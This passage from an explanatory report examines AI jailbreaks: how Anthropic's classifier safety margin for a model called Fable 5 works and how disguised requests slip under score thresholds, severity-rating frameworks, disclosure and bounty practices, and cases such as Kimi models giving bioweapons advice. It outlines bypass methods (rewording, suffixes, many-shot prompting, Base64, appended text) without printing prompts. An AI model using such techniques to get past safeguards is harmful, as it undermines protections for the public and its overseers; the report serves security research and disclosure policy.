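Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it believes are harmless. It calls these the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A request therefore has to look very clearly safe to get through.

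The margin works because most disguises make a request look only somewhat safer. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for danger and blocks everything above 60. A request for malware scores 80. An attacker rewrites it, the score falls to 50, and the request gets through. If the developer lowers the threshold to 40, the classifier blocks the rewritten request, but it also blocks honest requests that score above 40, such as a question about a faulty login page with a score of 45.

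The same disguise can still succeed with a milder request. If a request to look for simple coding flaws scores 65 and the disguise lowers the score to 35, the classifier lets the request through even with the stricter threshold. The attacker has bypassed the classifier but obtained something the developer blocked only as a precaution.

Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. The category also includes some jailbreaks that unlock ambiguous help, such as finding vulnerabilities that either a defender or an attacker could use. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific kind of dangerous help, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class. At the bookshop, the margin might cover all questions about a novel's last five chapters. Getting the assistant to describe the scenery in one of those chapters would be a minor jailbreak. Getting it to reveal the ending of one detective story would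 be narrow and harmful, and a prompt that revealed the ending of any novel would be universal.

Anthropic placed all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June in the minor category. It expected many more minor jailbreaks and some narrow harmful ones, and thought someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The three categories describe what a jailbreak unlocks, not how long it works or how many people can use it, so a minor jailbreak could spread widely and last for years.

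Because of this margin, the classifiers also block harmless requests from ordinary users, many of whom complained after the release. When the writer of Resilient Cyber used Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks, the classifiers blocked the question and Opus 4.8 took over. This is a particular problem for security researchers, because their legitimate questions often resemble an attacker's.

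### The patch

Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for this increase and says it will keep refining the classifier.

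The patch was ready by 30 June, 18 days after the directive. Those 18 days are a poor measure of how fast Anthropic can fix a jailbreak, because the company was also reviewing the evidence with the government, the model couldn't return until the controls ended, and it is unclear when Anthropic first saw the report. The bypass could have worked on the public product for only about three days, from the release until the suspension, and the patch stopped it from working once the model returned.

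Blocked requests again go to Opus 4.8, which could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit in Anthropic's test, so the patch does little to hinder an attacker attempting the exact tasks in Amazon's report. Its security value depends on whether it would also stop an attacker from using a similar technique to get help that only Fable 5 can give.

### What 99% says about variants

The 99% figure covers the technique in the report. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts it tested or how much they differed from Amazon's wording, and it gives no separate figure for variants. A classifier could block 99 of 100 near-copies of one prompt and still miss a request that gets the same result another way.

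An attacker could also get past a 99% block by trying repeatedly, so the percentage matters less than Anthropic's assurance that the answers that get through lack useful detail. Nobody outside the company has published a test of that assurance.

In Peng and colleagues' experiments on rapid patching, even the best method left unseen variants with 16 times as much of their original success as new attacks of the kind the detector had learned from. That ratio may not hold for Fable 5, but it shows that a figure for the known technique can be a very misleading guide to its variants.

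This bypass also has few distinctive features for a developer to detect. Many jailbreaks contain something that harmless requests rarely include, such as a cipher or an invented persona. The technique in Amazon's report was close to an ordinary task, since programmers ask models to find and fix flaws in their code every day. Attackers could easily evade a narrow patch by rewording their requests, while a broad one would block some of that ordinary work. The rise in false alarms suggests that the new classifier covers more than Amazon's exact wording, but it doesn't show how many harmful variants the classifier catches.

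No classifier is likely to eliminate the problem. The think tank CNAS argues that better data can improve a classifier, but that some of its boundary will always be exploitable. It says developers can still harden their defences enough to keep successful attacks to a minimum. Resilient Cyber describes a mathematical proof, published in June 2026 by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt. Such a proof shows that a successful prompt exists, but not how long an attacker would need to find it.

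### Three scales for severity

Anthropic argued that the dispute had grown partly because developers and governments had no common way to rate a jailbreak. Software security has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks when Fable 5 returned, and the Frontier Model Forum released Version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then. 0DIN, which pays for jailbreak reports, has its own formula in *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*.

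| | Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale | Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework | 0DIN's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks | Five tests on drugs, nerve agents, anthrax and copyrighted text |
| Reuse across requests | Number of distinct targets, tasks or attack types | Number of unrelated kinds of cyber work | Share of subjects, 30% of the score |
| Reuse across models | Not scored | Not scored | Vendors and models, 40% of the score |
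| Gain over existing tools | Scored; zero ends the scoring | Scored; limits the final rating | Not scored |
| Ease of use once known | Scored | Scored | Not scored |
| Ease of finding the technique | Scored | Scored | Not scored |
| Result | CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical) | Low to critical | 0 to 10 |

Anthropic's scale adds the scores from its four axes to give a level. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The sum sets a minimum, so reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique exposed one very dangerous vulnerability, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with other known weaknesses.

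The Forum scores jailbreaks on four components, each from 0 to 3. For capability gain, a 3 means the jailbroken model can do about as much as one without safeguards. For scope, it means the same jailbreak works, without redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of cyber work, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware. For ease of deployment, it means a novice can use the jailbreak, and for ease of discovery, it means anyone can look it up.

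Neither scale measures reuse as a success rate. A jailbreak that works on one in ten malware requests and one in ten requests to find vulnerabilities could plausibly get the Forum's top score for scope, though FAR.AI would not call it universal. A jailbreak that works on every malware request but nothing else would score lower on scope, and it would meet FAR.AI's 75% threshold only if malware requests made up most of the test.

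0DIN's formula comes closest to measuring how widely a jailbreak works, because it counts the models, vendors and subjects affected. To qualify for a reward, a technique must work on at least one model outside three families that 0DIN considers too easy to break, one of which is Grok. But the formula does not compare jailbreaks with existing tools. One of its tests asks for the opening chapter of *Harry Potter*, and a perfect copy counts as high-quality output even though anyone can find the chapter in a library.

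By Anthropic's account, the Fable 5 bypass would get zero for capability gain and therefore CJS-0, regardless of its other scores. It should also get the Forum's lowest rating, because capability gain limits the final rating there too. 0DIN's tests would miss it, since none of them covers cyberattacks.

### One jailbreak before and after publication

Suppose a specialist with privileged access spends months developing a prompt that makes a guarded model as useful for cyberattacks as an unguarded one. The prompt works for malware and for finding vulnerabilities, and a novice could use it. The specialist reports it privately, but someone later posts it on a public forum. Two years later, free tools can do everything the jailbroken model did.

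For the 0DIN score, take the values from the program's own worked example. The jailbreak works on 3 of 5 vendors, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, and its average output quality is 80%:

score = 10 × (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.7 + 0.30 × 0.667 + 0.30 × 0.8) = 6.95

| Stage | Forum's framework | Anthropic's scale | 0DIN's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported privately | 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 9 out of 12 | Zero for discoverability | 6.95 |
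| Posted publicly | 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 12 out of 12 | Full score for discoverability | 6.95 |
| Free tools can do the same | Lowest rating, because the gain is zero | CJS-0 | 6.95 if the same models are still vulnerable |

The public version closely resembles one of Anthropic's own examples for its rating scale. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes that example as a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and Anthropic rates it CJS-4. The private version has a lower total score, though its other scores might still be high enough for a serious rating.

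Publication raises the Forum's total from 9 to 12. The number of people who could use the jailbreak may have grown from one to many thousands, so a simple sum probably understates the increase. Anthropic's exponential levels could reflect the change better, but only if the three extra points move the jailbreak up a level.

The last row follows Anthropic's example of Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found it before then would have greatly helped attackers. Finding it today scores zero, because every scanner can detect it. The Forum's framework also uses a moving baseline, so a jailbreak's rating can fall even if nobody has patched it and the same text still works.

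### Who assigns the score

Software security's long experience with CVSS suggests some limits to all three scales. Resilient Cyber points out that a CVSS base score doesn't reflect whether attackers are using a vulnerability or what the affected system controls. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since stopped basing its patching deadlines on these scores. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot is likewise less dangerous than the same jailbreak in a model that can change a company's live systems. Anthropic's response plan partly allows for this. If attackers were using a jailbreak to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, the company would start deploying temporary protections as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

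Who scores a jailbreak may matter as much as the formula. In the Fable 5 case, the assessment depended entirely on capability gain, and the developer made that comparison itself. Resilient Cyber would prefer a jailbreak scale run by an independent security body such as OWASP, which already has a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. CNAS recommends a government process that collects reports of new jailbreaks, assesses their severity and decides on a proportionate response. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum include Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass, and Anthropic, the model's developer.

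## Publishing a jailbreak or keeping it private

Anthropic could patch the Fable 5 bypass only after it learned of Amazon's findings, so how long a jailbreak works depends partly on what its finder does with it. The finder can post it online, report it to the developer, enter it in a bounty program or keep it private.

Posting a jailbreak publicly gives it to thousands of new users, but also to the developer, who can train a detector on the text the same day. A private report gives the developer the same information without adding users. Bounty programs pay for such reports and usually require the finder to keep the jailbreak confidential. If the finder keeps the jailbreak private and doesn't report it, the developer has to notice it in its own records, which is harder when few people use it, and only sparingly.

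A shorter lifespan doesn't always mean less misuse:

total uses = users × uses per person per day × days until the patch

Suppose five readers keep the bookshop's proofreading prompt to themselves and each uses it four times a day. If the shop takes 200 days to notice, they get 4,000 endings. If one of them posts the prompt instead, 3,000 people might use it once a day for four days before the shop blocks it. They would get 12,000 endings, three times as many in a fiftieth of the time. If the finder instead reports the prompt privately to the shop and stops using it, only people who found it independently can get endings before the patch.

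### Notice before publication

Academic researchers usually tell developers about an attack before publishing it. Zou and colleagues did so with their suffixes in 2023, and Anthropic briefed other developers before describing many-shot prompting in April 2024. It is unclear how much notice either gave.

Both papers then explained the whole method, so the notice mainly gave developers time to block particular examples. After the suffix paper came out, for example, Meade and colleagues still tuned new suffixes that transferred to a version of GPT-3.5.

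The finder of the synthetic-data prompt published much less and waited longer. The prompt was discovered on 9 September 2025, and the first reports went to developers that month. A public description followed at least nine months later, without the text of the prompt. The finder still worried that an outline might help someone rebuild the attack.

Some developers had no obvious place to send such a report. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the nonprofit MATS, emailed a universal jailbreak to the safety address of xAI, the developer of Grok. He attached screenshots of several harmful responses, including redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), an essay in the magazine AI Frontiers.

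The essay doesn't identify the jailbreak, but the date fits the synthetic-data prompt, which had almost stopped working by Grok 4.5. If this was the same jailbreak, the company may have used the report without replying, or may have improved its safeguards for other reasons.

### Mindgard's report on Kimi

Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, had a similar experience with Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi. In July 2026, Mindgard got two models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to give advice on biological weapons and assassinations. It emailed Moonshot on 27 July, wrote again a week later, and published its findings on 12 September, 47 days after the first email.

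Mindgard says Moonshot made contact only after the BBC asked for comment in September, as reported in *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026). Moonshot therefore took between 36 and 65 days to reply. By 30 September, it was conducting an internal review and talking to Mindgard but had not announced a fix. The account of the unanswered emails comes from Mindgard and doesn't show whether anyone at Moonshot had read them.

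It is also unclear how dangerous the answers were. The researchers did not establish whether the advice would work, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. Moonshot told Mindgard that its models had refused such requests at a high rate in internal tests.

A model can refuse almost every direct harmful request and still have a serious jailbreak, which a company that measures only direct requests could miss. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) tested a later Kimi model for FAR.AI. It complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when the testers added the same short piece of text to each one. There is no evidence that this was Mindgard's attack.

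The timing of Mindgard's report matters because Kimi is an open-weight model. Kimi K3 was released on 16 July and its weights were due by 27 July, according to a joint assessment by the British and American government testing bodies (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Mindgard's first email arrived on 27 July. Callahan (2026) reports in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback.'* that the release went ahead.

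A quick reply could therefore have led Moonshot to patch its service and later models, but not the copies people had already downloaded. A report on an open-weight model is most useful between the launch of the hosted service and the release of the weights, which for K3 were at most 11 days apart.

Moonshot later tried a defence that does carry over to downloaded copies. It removed cyber-related data from the training of K3.1 Pro, so that a jailbroken copy would contain less knowledge about attacking computers. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the scores, and even 81.0% is higher than the previous model's score.

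The table gives the known intervals for these cases and for the outside tests of GPT-5.6.

| Jailbreak | Developer first told | First reply | Fix | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized suffixes | Before publication | Unclear | Unclear | 2023, full method |
| Many-shot prompting | Before publication | Unclear | Some mitigations on Claude before publication | April 2024, full method |
| Synthetic-data prompt | From September 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | After at least nine months, without the text |
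| Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm | 27 July 2026 | After 36 to 65 days | None announced by day 65 | Day 47 |
| GPT-5.6, found by four companies | From 3 June 2026 | Unclear | Within about five weeks | 9 July 2026, in outline |

OpenAI had invited the four companies to test GPT-5.6 and was waiting for their results, while Mindgard and Barton-Cooper sent theirs to developers that had not asked for them. This suggests that an agreed reporting channel speeds up fixes, although OpenAI's approaching release also gave it a reason to act quickly.

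### Hoarding and underground trade

The Spokesman-Review reports that some people keep new jailbreaks secret so that AI companies won't close the loophole before they can use it, but it gives no figures.

The best data come from Shen and colleagues' study of role-play prompts, which found that some Discord users tried to keep their prompts off public platforms. The study doesn't show that secrecy made the prompts last longer, because the researchers never tested how long the same prompts would have lasted in public. They could also study only groups they were able to join, so the data exclude the most secretive ones.

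People can also share jailbreaking techniques privately by teaching them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in these techniques to get help with weapons and plan attacks. Patching one jailbreak prompt would do little to stop people who have learned to write their own.

The evidence for underground sales is more indirect. Anthropic has argued that people who find jailbreaks may sell them on a black market if they have no legitimate, well-paid way to report them. This argument gives a reason to expect such a trade but includes no record of prices or buyers.

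A seller would have trouble keeping a jailbreak working, because every buyer can copy it, overuse it or report it. If each buyer independently had a 5% chance of exposing it in a given month (an invented figure), the chance of exposure that month would be about 10% with two buyers and about 64% with 20. A jailbreak that sells well should therefore stop working sooner than one with a single careful owner. Estimating the real rate would require records from sellers or from a developer's investigations.

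### What the bounty programs offer

Bounties are meant to make reporting a jailbreak more attractive than selling it or keeping it private. When Anthropic announced one in August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot responses, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak of a safety system it had not yet released. It raised the maximum to $25,000 for a later test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

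The current version of Anthropic's bounty program runs through HackerOne, a company that manages bounties for other firms. *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* lists as one aim giving people a single legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. The program could therefore help Anthropic stop shared prompts from working, as well as find unknown ones.

OpenAI (2025) opened a bounty in July of that year, offering $25,000 to the first person to get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions with one prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several prompts. For GPT-5 that August, OpenAI (2025) kept the same prizes but required that the prompt not trigger moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five. On 9 July of that year, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private program and doubled the $25,000 reward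 to $50,000.

In its rounds up to April 2026, OpenAI offered the full prize only for the first universal jailbreak. A participant with a one-in-ten chance of being first could expect $2,500 on average, or $25 an hour if the search took 100 hours, as one search did in Anthropic's bounties. OpenAI could also pay smaller amounts for partial success, at its discretion.

0DIN works across developers rather than for a single one. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) reports that 0DIN receives hundreds of submissions a month. 0DIN tells the affected companies first and keeps each finding secret during an embargo. It has since published six of these techniques as ready-made tests for two free security tools, one from Nvidia and one from Microsoft, so that anyone can check whether a model is still vulnerable. Each technique had worked on several leading models when it was discovered.

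| | Anthropic's HackerOne program | OpenAI's biology program | Anthropic's cyber channel | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Universal jailbreaks of its classifiers | Universal jailbreaks on set biology questions | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Jailbreaks of many companies' models |
| Pay | Up to $25,000 in the test on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $50,000 since July 2026 | None | Pays for reports |
| Confidentiality | Permanent unless Anthropic consents | Covers all prompts, answers, findings and messages | No contract; finder agrees the timing with Anthropic | Until the embargo ends |
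| Publication after a fix | Only with consent | Barred by the same contract | Allowed | 0DIN publishes some techniques |

None of these arrangements gives the public a record of how long each repair took. Anthropic has published how many serious jailbreaks people found through its bounties and how long they needed, but not when it fixed each one. Thal's list of six techniques has no repair dates either.

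### The case against permanent silence

In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued that this system fails the people best placed to help. Many developers have no official route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. Google told users to rely on the feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these buttons, they could mark a response as unsafe, but they could not describe the jailbreak that produced it and got no acknowledgement.

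Google's reason is that such problems need long-term work by several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Experiments by Peng and colleagues support this, though Google is right that a quick patch leaves some variants working.

The developers may also have legal reasons not to answer. Legal scholars have warned that a written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. That would give a company an incentive not to acknowledge a report, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence that any particular company stayed silent for this reason.

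Their main complaint about the bounties is the non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which forbids participants from discussing what they found. Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. The agreements also leave unclear whether someone who finds a prompt that works on several companies' models may tell the other companies. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign one for the "privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

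There are good reasons for some secrecy. A public report of an unpatched jailbreak gives attackers a working tool. Even after the developer patches it, the same prompt may still work on another company's model, an older snapshot or downloaded weights, and attackers can use the published text to develop variants. A developer must also protect all its customers, so it has reason to want secrecy guaranteed by contract rather than promised by someone it doesn't know.

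Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept most of this. They would still let NDAs cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could inform governments and other affected developers at any time. They also want programs that run all year, published grading criteria with a right of appeal, and companies to exchange jailbreak data regularly. The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement to do this, but the public doesn't know how much its members use it.

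In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would vet the people who submit jailbreaks, grade each submission, and tell every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time. The companies would fund the rewards and have a limited time to fix the problem before the finder could publish. The clearinghouse would be modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws this way since 1988. FLARE-AI, a tool that university researchers released in July 2026, already sends reports about AI systems to that centre, but developers don't have to respond.

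The comparison with software is imperfect. Programmers can often correct the faulty lines and confirm that the flaw is gone, whereas a jailbreak patch lowers the attack's success rate. The clearinghouse would have to decide how low the rate must be and whether to count reworded versions of the attack.

A deadline makes sense even so, because secrecy loses value as other people find the same thing. If independent discoveries happen at random, once every T days on average, then:

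chance that someone else has found it after t days = 1 − e^(−t/T)

If T is 100 days, that chance is 26% after 30 days and 59% after 90. Pliny's rediscovery of the synthetic-data framing is only one case, too few to estimate T. T could be several years for a jailbreak that took months of specialist work, which would justify a longer embargo than for a simple combination of public techniques.

Much of the essay's evidence comes from the programs' own terms and what happened to its two authors. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and governments and publishes rankings, so he has an interest in how much outside testers may disclose. But the wording of the contracts is not in dispute, and Anthropic's cyber channel for Fable 5 shows that a developer can take reports without a contract. Anthropic set up the channel after the suspension, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave see that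 as a sign that outside pressure mattered more than the severity of the risk.

### Whether disclosure shortens a jailbreak's life

A report can lead to a patch, as reports did for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Nobody knows how long those jailbreaks would have lasted without a report, since routine updates also stop undisclosed jailbreaks.

Base64 encoding almost stopped working as a jailbreak on GPT-4 within months of Wei and colleagues' report to OpenAI, though it still worked with milder questions. The disclosure may have led to this change, but OpenAI could also have found the problem in its own records.

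The role-play prompts allow a rough comparison between more and less widely shared texts. On the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, prompts from the large families kept about 15% of their March success rate, and prompts from the small families kept about 25%. We would expect this if publicity leads developers to patch jailbreaks. However, the difference is modest, and the two groups also differed in wording and subject. All the prompts had circulated online to some extent, so the comparison has no private group.

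These data don't separate the effect of disclosure from that of ordinary updates. Repair times published by a clearinghouse wouldn't either, because they would not cover jailbreaks that nobody reported.

Randomly delaying some reports could show whether reporting a jailbreak to the developer shortens the time it works. Researchers would collect new jailbreaks that work on a live product, report a randomly chosen half at once, and report the rest after 30 days. They would test both groups on the same schedule, with the same requests and grader, and record when each jailbreak fell below a stated success rate. Unrelated updates would affect both groups equally, so any difference in the first 30 days would come from the reports. Testing reworded versions of each jailbreak would show whether the developer had patched the technique or only the exact text. To measure the effect of publicity, the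 researchers could post a third group online.

Delaying a report on a weapons jailbreak would be indefensible, so the study would have to use jailbreaks that unlock only mild material, such as copyrighted text. Developers may fix those less urgently. Testing might also alert the developer to reported and unreported jailbreaks equally. The unreported ones would then stop working sooner, making reporting look less useful than it is.

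A small study would be enough. If updates alone stopped 30% of jailbreaks within 30 days and reports raised that to 60%, about 40 jailbreaks in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The jailbreaks would have to be different enough that a single patch couldn't stop several. 0DIN receives hundreds of submissions a month, though many may be variants of one another.
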